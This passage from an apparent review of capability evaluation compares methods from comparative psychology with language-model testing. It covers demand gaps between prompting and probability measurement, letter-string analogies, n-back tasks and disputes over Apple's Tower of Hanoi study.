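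Taken as a general argument about failed tests, his reasoning has four steps:

1. An animal's score depends on its perception, movement and motivation as well as on its intelligence.
2. Experimenters can never test every condition that affects these.
3. For any failure, therefore, some untested condition may be the cause.
4. Therefore no failure shows that the animal lacks the capability.

The experiments on dogs and chimpanzees are good evidence for step 1, and step 2 is hard to deny, since one could always vary another condition. Step 3 follows if "may" means only that the explanation is possible. Step 4 does not follow without the further premise that a conclusion is justified only once every possible alternative has been excluded, and no claim in science meets that standard. The standard would also prevent anyone from crediting an animal with a capability, because an undetected cue may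 explain any success. Macphail did not apply it everywhere, since he accepted that other animals lack the human capacity for language.

Someone who blames a failure on the apparatus should name the feature responsible and predict that the animal will pass once that feature is removed. Seed and colleagues made such a prediction, and it could have failed, since the chimpanzees might have kept losing their food to the trap even when they didn't need a tool. A critic whose prediction fails can name another feature, but each failed prediction makes the next one less credible.

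Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that a species has some capability, and that each new version of the test would detect it half the time if it is present and never if it is absent. The probability that the species has the capability falls to 33% after one failure, 11% after three and 3% after five.

This assumes that the versions fail for independent reasons. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that every version contains the same unnoticed obstacle, which would make even a capable animal fail all of them. Five failures then leave the probability that the animal is capable at 18%, and no number of further failures brings it below about 17%. Macphail's worry now applies only to this shared obstacle, and the only remedy is to use tests that differ as much as possible.

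*What factors really influence domestic dogs' search for an item dropped down a diagonal tube?* reports a series of experiments in which the experimenter drops food into the top of a slanting tube and the dog has to search the cup at the bottom end. Two-year-old children tend to search directly below the point where the object went in, as if it had fallen straight down, and earlier researchers thought that dogs made the same mistake. The dogs in the new experiments showed no sign of this mistake, but they still could not find the food.

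The experimenters then tested other possible explanations for the dogs' failure. When the tube was transparent, the dogs succeeded, so they wanted the food and could operate the apparatus. When the tube was opaque but they could hear the food rolling down it, they failed. They did not simply choose the nearest cup, but they preferred to start searching in the middle. After the experimenters removed the sources of bias they had found, the dogs improved but still did not perform above chance. The experimenters concluded that dogs cannot reason about the tube.

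The transparent tube is important because it is the kind of positive control that the failed false-belief replications lacked. The last experiment is the weak point, because a result "not above chance" can come from an animal that is guessing or from one whose modest ability the experiment was too small to detect. If 11 dogs each chose once between two cups, at least nine would have to choose correctly for the result to count as better than guessing by the usual 5% standard. If dogs really chose correctly 70% of the time, an experiment of that size would fail to meet that standard about 69% of the time. Since the dogs in the tube experiments improved when the biases were gone, they may have a small remaining ability that the last experiment missed.

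Comparative psychologists have no formal standard for showing that an animal lacks a capability. In practice, they are persuaded when animals that pass a closely matched control keep failing very different versions of a test, in samples large enough to detect a modest ability. The case is stronger if another species passes with the same apparatus, as the apes did with the cups, and if a simpler rule predicts the errors, as "go to where the food was last visible" does for dogs. Even then, later experiments can change the conclusion. Dolphins had repeatedly passed tests of visible displacement and failed tests of invisible displacement. In *Visible and invisible displacement with dynamic visual occlusion in bottlenose dolphins* (2015), Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues changed the objects and the way they disappeared, and the dolphins succeeded on eight of ten first trials. Ten trials is a small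 sample, but the result is enough to reopen the question of whether dolphins can follow invisible displacement.

### Clever Hans

Researchers who look hard for hidden obstacles can make the opposite mistake of accepting a success that the setting produced. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was sincere, and Hans could also answer questions from other people.

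The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. People who knew the answer tensed slightly when the tapping began and relaxed when it reached the right number, without being aware of it, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. He was very good at reading people, but his audience believed he was working out the answers himself.

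The dogs in the 2004 experiment similarly seemed to follow hidden movements when the container was beside the right box, but seemed unable to when it was elsewhere. The container's position could therefore inflate or depress the score. Experimenters who simplify a test need to check for this, because removing an obstacle may introduce a cue. In dog research, the experimenter is an obvious possible source of cues, since dogs readily follow human pointing and, according to Lea and Osthaus, social details of the procedure strongly affect how they search.

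### Applying the lessons to AI

Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI researchers face both errors and should therefore adopt the methods of comparative psychology. Their paper is a short proposal with no new experiments, so its argument depends on its examples.

Language models did badly on sums with long numbers, but these tests may have underestimated their ability to add. A model receives a long number as several tokens, and the tokens of two such numbers may not line up the way columns do on paper. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that models did much better when commas divided the digits into groups of three from the right. The commas don't change the sum or give away the answer, so adding them meets the standard that the conservation experiments suggested for removing a demand. Because performance improved with the commas, this is stronger evidence than Müller and colleagues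 had about dogs.

Voudouris and colleagues use image recognition as an example of overestimation. Neural networks can match or beat people at naming the objects in photographs, but they fail when the images are changed in tiny ways that people cannot see. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mostly on superficial features, such as texture, and don't recognise objects as people do. The comparison with Hans is imperfect because he lost his cue whenever the questioner did not know the answer, whereas ordinary photographs contain textures, so a network that uses them will keep naming objects correctly until someone tampers with the image.

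In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which also means making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. They caution that their advice on testing for human-likeness may not carry over to benchmarks of superhuman ability. A dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to those benchmarks, because a network is compromised even if the model broke into it by a method no human would use. An evaluator should discount a success that depends on a cue found only in the test, such as a password left in the task files by mistake, but has no reason to discount one that depends on patterns also found in real networks.

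The test also has to suit the system. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out that crows and octopuses have such different bodies and social lives that researchers need different measures of success for each. They argue that the same applies to a language model and a swarm of delivery robots. For a language model, the required command format might be the equivalent of the cage or stick in an animal experiment.

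AI evaluators have an advantage over Bitterman because they can restart a language model from the same state thousands of times and change a single feature of the test on each run, more cheaply than any animal laboratory could. An animal remembers earlier trials, so testing it under one condition changes it before the next. This may be why Clark and Leavens got different results from dogs that experienced both conditions and dogs that experienced only one.

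## Two ways of putting the same question to a language model

Researchers can put one question to a language model in two forms and compare the scores. Hu and Levy (2023) did this with questions about English in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Models usually scored lower when they had to answer a question about a sentence than when the researchers directly measured the probabilities the models gave to words. Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether the more demanding form hurts weaker models more, as it seems to hurt younger children more. If the loss depends on the model, a correction worked out on one model will be wrong for another.

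### Asking a question and reading off a probability

At every step, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it anything. One of Hu and Frank's items is the pair "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The pair can serve in either of two tests:

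- In the low-demand test, the model receives each sentence by itself. It passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.
- In the high-demand test, the model receives a question about which of two numbered sentences is more grammatical, followed by both sentences. It passes if "1" or "2", whichever is correct, is the more probable answer.

The two sentences begin with the same four words, so the low-demand test depends almost entirely on whether "chair" or "chairs" is more probable after "that". A model that assigns "chair" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "chairs" 1 in 20,000 passes easily, although it would almost never write either sentence. To pass the high-demand test, it must also understand the question, compare the sentences and match the better one to its number.

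Some models tend to choose the same answer position whatever the sentences are. Hu and Frank therefore asked each question twice, swapping the sentences the second time, so that a model that always answers "1" scores 50%, the same as guessing. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) also reports how consistent the answers are when the order changes, which helps distinguish a preference for one position from ignorance of grammar.

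Hu and Levy tried three wordings of the question on six models, three of them from OpenAI. Reading off a model's probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking it, and the two methods agreed less the more the question differed from predicting the next word. They concluded that a model's failure on a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the linguistic knowledge. Other researchers had been inferring a lack of knowledge from such failures. Dentella and colleagues, for example, had asked GPT-3 to judge the grammar of unusual sentences and inferred from its answers that it had "a critical lack of understanding" of even common words.

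The linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction between competence and performance for language models. A person who has trouble with a sentence may understand it with more time, but a model's probabilities follow from its parameters and the preceding text, so Katzir held that its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy replied that a model can encode a grammatical distinction in the probabilities it assigns to sentences and still fail to use it when answering a question. They proposed treating what the model encodes as its competence and how it uses this to answer questions as its performance.

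### Four kinds of task and thirteen models

Hu and Frank tested this contrast on grammar and word prediction. For word prediction, they used short passages whose last word depends on the whole text. One describes an outdoor breakfast and ends by saying that the water was so cold it almost made up for the lack of "coffee". Hu and Frank measured the probability of "coffee" either directly after the passage or after a question asking which word was most likely to come next.

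They also compared producing an answer with choosing one, using two kinds of reasoning problem. The first was a grid of digits with a missing entry:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same along each row, while the first and last digits each run through the same three values in a different order. The missing entry is therefore 8 2 3. The second kind of problem had a tempting wrong answer. A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the answer that comes to mind is $3.

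In the high-demand version, the model had to write the answer. In the low-demand version, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed set of answers, without showing it the options. In an ordinary multiple-choice exam, by contrast, the model has to read the options and name one.

The 13 models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and came from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Hu and Frank also tested copies of OLMo 7B saved at ten points during its training.

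### Measuring the demand gap

Hu and Frank measured the demand gap in log odds for every task scored as right or wrong. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of those odds. The demand gap is then

logit(*p* on the low-demand test) − logit(*p* on the high-demand test).

Suppose a small model scores 60% on the low-demand test and 20% on the high-demand one. Its odds are 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 6, so its gap in log odds is the logarithm of 6, or 1.79. A larger model that scores 90% and 80% has odds of 9 and 4, so its gap is 0.81. The larger model's gap is also smaller in percentage points, at 10 compared with 40.

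The two scales can give different answers about which gap is larger. A model that scores 60% on the low-demand test and 40% on the high-demand test has a gap of 20 points, or 0.81 in log odds. A model that scores 99% and 95% has a gap of only 4 points, but 1.65 in log odds, because it fails five times as often on the high-demand test. The second model's gap is therefore a fifth of the first's in percentage points but about twice as large in log odds. Percentage points are easier to interpret when estimating how many tasks a model will complete. Log odds are more sensitive to differences near 0% or 100%, where a change of a few points can be a large proportional change in the success or failure rate.

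For word prediction, which has no pass mark, Hu and Frank took the difference between the two log probabilities of the correct word. They then tested whether the gap depended on the number of parameters:

| Task | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Did the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit grids | Write the missing digits | Compare fixed answers | Yes (z = 2.63, p = 0.009) |
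| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the correct and tempting answers | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Yes (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (z = 2.00, p = 0.046) |

The p-value is the probability of a relationship at least this strong if size made no difference. The grammar result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In all three significant cases, larger models tended to have smaller gaps.

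The exception was the Pythia family, whose gap on the reasoning problems stayed roughly level as the models grew. On grammar, neither Pythia nor OLMo did noticeably better than guessing when asked a question, at any size tested. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia differs because it was trained on about a tenth as much text as the other families. If so, adding parameters doesn't help a model cope with a demand until it has had enough training.

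The saved copies of OLMo 7B support this. On word prediction, the low-demand score rose quickly and levelled off early in training, while the high-demand score kept rising. The low-demand score also improved faster at first on the digit grids. The interaction between task demand and training time was significant in both cases (p = 0.008 for the grids and below 0.0001 for word prediction). Hu and Frank left out the other two tasks because even the finished model did poorly on the high-demand versions.

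### How a gradual gain can look sudden

Some capabilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, which AI researchers call emergence. Hu and Frank point out that the model size at which a capability appears depends partly on the test. In an invented example, four models of increasing size have a capability that rises in equal steps, and a low-demand test measures it accurately. A high-demand test adds five independent auxiliary steps, all of which must succeed.

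| Model | Low-demand score | Success on each auxiliary step | High-demand score | Demand gap (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.6% | 5.5 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 5% | 3.7 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 26% | 2.4 |
| D | 90% | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |

An evaluator who had only the high-demand test would see almost no sign of the capability in models A and B, then a 44-point jump between C and D. The capability and performance on the auxiliary steps both improved gradually. The jump comes from multiplying several rising probabilities together.

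If model B is the strongest one available, the high-demand test gives little warning that model D, two sizes up, will succeed most of the time. A low-demand test shows that model B already has most of the capability, but not when the auxiliary steps will stop being an obstacle, so evaluators would need to track those steps separately. The example also does not show that every sudden gain is an illusion. If the low-demand score jumps too, the auxiliary demands do not explain the gain.

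### What the low-demand score is worth

Guessing can inflate the demand gap in Hu and Frank's comparison of writing with choosing. A model that knows nothing will get about half of the answers right when choosing between two, but will almost never write the correct answer by accident. If it scores 50% and 1%, its demand gap is 4.6 even though it has no hidden capability, while a strong model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. Part of the shrinking gap in the reasoning tasks could therefore reflect weak models guessing. In the grammar test, guessing gives 50% in both versions, so a gap there is better evidence that the model has learned something that the question fails to measure, even though the test's p-value was the highest of the three significant ones.

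The problem about the coat shows how the low-demand score can mislead. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, $3. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer, $1.50, to the tempting one, but gave much more weight to odd answers that were neither. Their slight preference is poor evidence of careful reasoning, because they probably failed to work out even the tempting answer, which takes some arithmetic.

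Comparing two answers also doesn't show how likely the model is to produce the right one. This matters in safety testing when an attacker can check the result, for instance by running code to see whether it breaks into a system. If a model writes working code in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 87% of the time. If another model does so once in a million attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Both models might assign a higher probability to the working code than to a faulty alternative, so evaluators need to measure the probability of success as well as compare the answers.

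Contrary to Hu and Frank's result, West and colleagues found that, across a range of tasks, models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them. Hu and Frank suggest this was because the wrong options in that study included decoys designed to be hard to reject. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to tell in advance which version has the lower demand. Hu and Frank judged demands informally, treating them as low when a test resembled what the models had learned to do in training or narrowed the range of possible answers. An evaluator who labels the higher-scoring version "low-demand" because of its score has not explained why it scored higher.

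The high-demand scores might also have been higher with more effort at elicitation. Hu and Frank tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions, using one wording for each of their two questions about language and no worked examples.

### Lampinen's comparison with people

In Andrew Lampinen's study, worked examples in the prompt brought models up to the level of people on sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen was responding to Lakretz and colleagues, whose sentences put the subject far from its verb. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the other nouns in between. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given examples did well even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

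The examples may have taught the models something rather than just shown them what the task was. This makes little difference to the comparison with people, who had practised too. It matters more for finding out what the models had already learned from ordinary text. It usually doesn't matter to a safety evaluator, because an attacker can put examples in a prompt as easily as Lampinen did.

### When asking works better

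Later studies have tested models that, unlike Hu and Frank's, have learned to follow instructions. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 such models, with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters, on which word in a sentence should be emphasized. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

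All 17 models scored above chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities they gave the two sentences. In small models, this worked better than asking which sentence was better, as Hu and Frank would predict. Such questions are therefore hard for small models even after instruction training. But asking worked better in several larger models, by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models, and it produced the three best scores, between 91% and 95%.

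Pasternak's explanation is that reading off probabilities also places a demand on the model. A model rarely puts a word in bold without being asked, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is harder to detect. When the sentences are part of a question, the model only has to read the bold type. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual bold markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Scores generally fell, but they fell less when the models were asked to choose. Across 17 models and two wordings of the question, asking gave significantly higher scores than reading off probabilities in 5 of 34 comparisons with the usual markers and in 12 of 34 with the random strings.

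The results support Pasternak's prediction, but they cover only one feature of English and depend heavily on how the models are asked. The models did worst when they were given one sentence at a time and had to label it acceptable or unacceptable. In that format, they scored at about chance with the invented symbols.

Pasternak suggests trying other kinds of text that models avoid writing, such as socially unacceptable language. Instructions for causing harm would also fit. A model that has learned not to write them may give them very low probabilities for reasons unrelated to what it knows, so measuring probabilities would not necessarily get around a refusal.

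Other recent results are mixed. Pasternak cites Song and colleagues (2025), who found that asking had a slight but significant advantage in sufficiently large models. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all" and found no consistent advantage for either method.

Researchers also disagree about what sentence probabilities measure. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that a model learns to predict likely text, so a higher probability may show only that a sentence is more likely, not that it is more grammatical. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) provide some evidence by replacing common words with rare ones while keeping the same grammatical contrast. The sentences became much less probable, but the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence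 the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in the seven base models. The drop was larger where the grammar depends on the particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. Word frequency therefore accounts for little of the overall score, although other influences on probability may still affect it.

White and Arase's results also show a large demand gap in a recent model. With common words, a small Gemma 4 model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 78% of pairs, but chose it in only 56% when the researchers asked whether each sentence was acceptable, a gap of about 1.0 in log odds.

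Pasternak proposes that the two methods may measure different abilities, with sentence probabilities closer to how a model produces language and answers to questions closer to how it understands language. If so, Hu and Levy oversimplify when they equate competence with sentence probabilities. An evaluator would then have to decide which ability matters for the risk in question, or test both.

### "Thinks" in false-belief tests

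The wording of the text matters even when researchers read off probabilities. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 models 192 versions of stories like the one about Maxi and the chocolate. In the false-belief versions, the character is away when the object moves, as Maxi was. In the true-belief versions, the character sees it move. The final sentence leads up to the object's location with either "thinks" or "goes to get", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible locations.

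The results for OLMo 2, before any training in following instructions, show what the wording does:

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

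Averaged over false-belief and true-belief stories, the 13-billion-parameter model does worse with "thinks" than with "goes to get", at 56% against 72%. "Thinks" raises its score on false-belief stories from 54% to 94%, which on its own might suggest that "goes to get" conceals an ability. But on the true-belief stories, a control in which the correct answer changes, "thinks" lowers the score from 90% to 19%. Moore and Frye found a similar problem with the naughty teddy, which made children more likely to say "the same" whether or not it was true.

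Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a pattern in English usage. People tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be wrong and "knows" it when it is right, so "thinks" makes the model more likely to name the place where the object is not. To support this, they calculated the average difference in a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity between the two wordings, then added it to the model's activity while it processed "goes to get" stories. The model then did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as it would have with "thinks".

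Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, while reasoning training increased it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) instead found that reasoning training made models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, so its effect is unsettled. It is also uncertain what any of these scores measure. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, describes considerable debate about the construct validity of false-belief tests for language models.

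### Does the gap survive in the strongest models?

Nobody has published Hu and Frank's comparison for the strongest current models. It requires the probability a model assigns to every token in a given text, which companies often do not provide. OpenAI stopped providing these probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. The largest models in Hu and Frank's study had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in White and Arase's had 72 billion. All were open models, and Hu and Frank's are now several generations old.

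The trend suggests that frontier models have little trouble with a plain question about which of two sentences is better, since much weaker models already answer such questions well. But they may still lose points because of how a test is presented. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of stories about beliefs. Depending on the presentation, average accuracy on the 14 main questions ranged from 78% to 88%, and the number of models with a perfect score on them ranged from 16 to 34.

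A frontier model that easily answers a two-sentence question may still fail because of an awkward tool or a long series of commands. Hu and Frank's finding that the gap shrinks as models get larger applies to the demands they tested, and evaluators cannot assume it holds for tool use or long command sequences. Developers can access their own models' probabilities and could repeat the original comparison before release. For tool use and longer tasks, they would have to change the setup and run the test again.

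## Disputed cases: counting, memory tasks and the Tower of Hanoi

Hu and Frank could call answering "1" or "2" an auxiliary demand without much argument, because hardly anyone thinks it is part of knowing English grammar. In three harder cases since 2023, researchers have agreed that a model failed but disagreed about whether the step it failed at was part of the capability being tested.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

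In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and has to make the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did better than the average student on most problems of this kind.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on an alphabet it had seen many times in training. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West began each problem with a made-up alphabet, starting x y l k w b f z t n. In that alphabet n follows t, so b f z t becomes b f z n, just as a b c d becomes a b c e in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

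Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic. They used 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, as well as alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the unfamiliar alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

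Webb and his colleagues argued that the models failed because they count badly, and a model has to find each letter's position in a list to work with an unfamiliar alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested this by giving GPT-4 a tool for running code. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without the tool and did about as well as people with it. The same version with the tool scored 22.5% when they told it not to run code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference in the setup.

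GPT-4 wrote code for counting without being told to. It used the code only to turn letters into positions, so it still had to work out the rule. About 38% of its remaining errors followed a different but valid rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. The evidence is thinner than for GPT-4 without code, because Webb and colleagues marked the code-assisted answers by hand and therefore used only 120 problems instead of 600, according to the 2024 preprint of their paper.

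Lewis and Mitchell do not accept that the problems require counting. A solver can see that n comes after t in an unfamiliar alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters in these alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. It seemed to have the abilities that the simplest problems require, but it still got many of them wrong.

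Webb and colleagues got a contrary result when they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, for distances from −2 to 2. The model was right only 10.8% of the time. Guessing among those five distances would be right 20% of the time, so it may have misunderstood the question as well as miscounted. The two results are compatible, because finding the letter printed next to t is easier than working out a signed distance, and some of the analogy problems use steps of two.

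Lewis and Mitchell's better objection is that code may remove the unfamiliarity the test was meant to pose, because converting b f z t to 6 7 8 9 turns the problem into a familiar one about consecutive numbers. Code also helped less with sorting letters and repairing a faulty sequence. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve hard problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did the recasting by itself.

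Two changes to the prompt would distinguish these interpretations better than code does. The first would list each letter's neighbours ("n follows t") without converting letters to numbers. The second would leave the alphabet as it is but state the rule ("replace the last letter with the next one"). GPT-4 had trouble finding letters if it improved only with the list of neighbours, and was failing at the analogy if it improved only with the stated rule.

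Newer models have made the original failure look less fundamental. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 of these problems each:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
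| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' experiment had averaged 51.5% with steps of two, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with steps of one at its lowest reasoning setting, so room to reason accounts for some of its success. Long and colleagues do not say whether any of the models could run code, so their results cannot settle what had held GPT-4 back. They do show that a language model can handle a scrambled alphabet, but the ability can be uneven. Qwen repaired only 3% of faulty sequences with steps of two while scoring 62.7% overall.

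### Memory or misunderstanding?

Psychologists use the n-back task to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier, and scores fall as *n* rises.

Gong and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 also got worse on 2-back and 3-back, and took this as a working-memory limit similar to the human one. Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that the models had not grasped the task. (This is a different Hu and a different Lewis from those already mentioned.)

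Gong and colleagues' reading has some merit. The instructions for 3-back differ from those for 1-back by a single number, so a model that understands one should understand the other, while the amount to remember grows. However, a language model normally receives all the earlier letters again at every step, so none are lost, although it may still fail to pick out the right one.

Suppose a model has a perfect memory but compares each letter with the one before it (1-back) when asked to compare it with the one two places back (2-back). Shown F, K, F, F, it will miss the match at the third letter and report a false one at the fourth. If a third of the letters are 2-back matches, an eighth are 1-back matches, and the two are independent, the model will get 62.5% of its answers right. Judged by that score alone, it looks like a model that understands the task but often forgets.

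We can distinguish a model that forgets from one that does the wrong task by looking at its errors. A forgetful model should make scattered mistakes, while a model doing the wrong task will give answers that fit 1-back almost perfectly. Hu and Lewis compared open models of varying ability, tried other prompts, tested the best model on tasks up to 10-back and examined which parts of the text the models attended to. They concluded that poor performance was due "at least in part" to models misunderstanding the task or failing to keep to it.

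"At least in part" allows that a memory limit may also contribute. Keeping to a rule over a long series of letters is also arguably part of what working memory does, and if so, understanding the instructions is the only clearly auxiliary demand. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows what current models can do. They are more useful as lessons about method, because a model's performance curve that falls like the human one is weak evidence that the decline has the same cause.

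### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

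In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens, and excluded answers that did not follow the requested format. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles got large enough. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the sharp decline on the Tower of Hanoi came at around eight disks.

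Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test. The models had to list every move, and the list grows very fast. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move:

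| Disks | Moves (2ⁿ − 1) | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list at 98.8% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 69% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 22% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.0004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Listing the moves for 15 disks would take five times the token budget, so a model's failure to do so is no evidence about its reasoning. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list takes up 4% of the budget. An earlier draft of Lawsen's reply assumed that models must rewrite the whole list at every step, which would exhaust the budget at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models do not do this, so the token limit no longer predicts a collapse near that point.

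Lawsen then proposed that the models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may well explain some failures, but not the broken rules and repeated positions that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes in the longer solutions. It also replaces a real limit with a perceived one, a kind of retreat that Macphail's argument allows indefinitely. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a later study that used only the Tower of Hanoi, set a budget of 30,000 tokens and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

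The last column of the table suggests a more ordinary explanation. If a model gets each move right 98.8% of the time and never corrects a slip, its score drops from 69% at five disks to 5% at eight. That looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same at both sizes. This would also explain why the algorithm did not help, since knowing the method does not prevent slips, but not why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

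Researchers could test why performance collapses on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles by showing a model one position from partway through a solution and asking only for the next move. If accuracy per move stays level as disks are added, the collapse comes from occasional errors accumulating over a longer solution. If accuracy falls, the model is having more trouble choosing the right move.

Lawsen changed the task in a different way, asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. But this program is a standard programming exercise that a model can write from memory. A better test would change the rules so that the standard program gives the wrong answer, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs.

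Lawsen's criticism was most clearly right about River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking certain rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers scored the models as failing. Those items should be excluded, but failures on smaller, solvable versions still count, as do failures on the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

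The models in Apple's study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best models. Their performance collapsed at eight disks in early 2025, which was a poor basis for a claim about what reasoning models can ever do.

### Criteria for an auxiliary demand

Counting easily meets Millière and Rathkopf's criterion of conceptual independence, since a person who cannot count can still see that two situations are alike. Writing out the 1,023 moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution is independent of knowing how to solve the puzzle, but not of carrying out a long procedure without mistakes, which Shojaee and colleagues also wanted to measure. Researchers can apply the criterion only after they agree on what the capability is, and they usually disagree about that.

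Millière and Rathkopf also look for a separate cause within the system. They count a demand as auxiliary for a particular system if the failure comes from parts that play no role when the system succeeds. This explains how a step can be trivial for people but not for a model. People solving a scrambled-alphabet problem must also keep track of steps along the alphabet, but they can glance back at the page.

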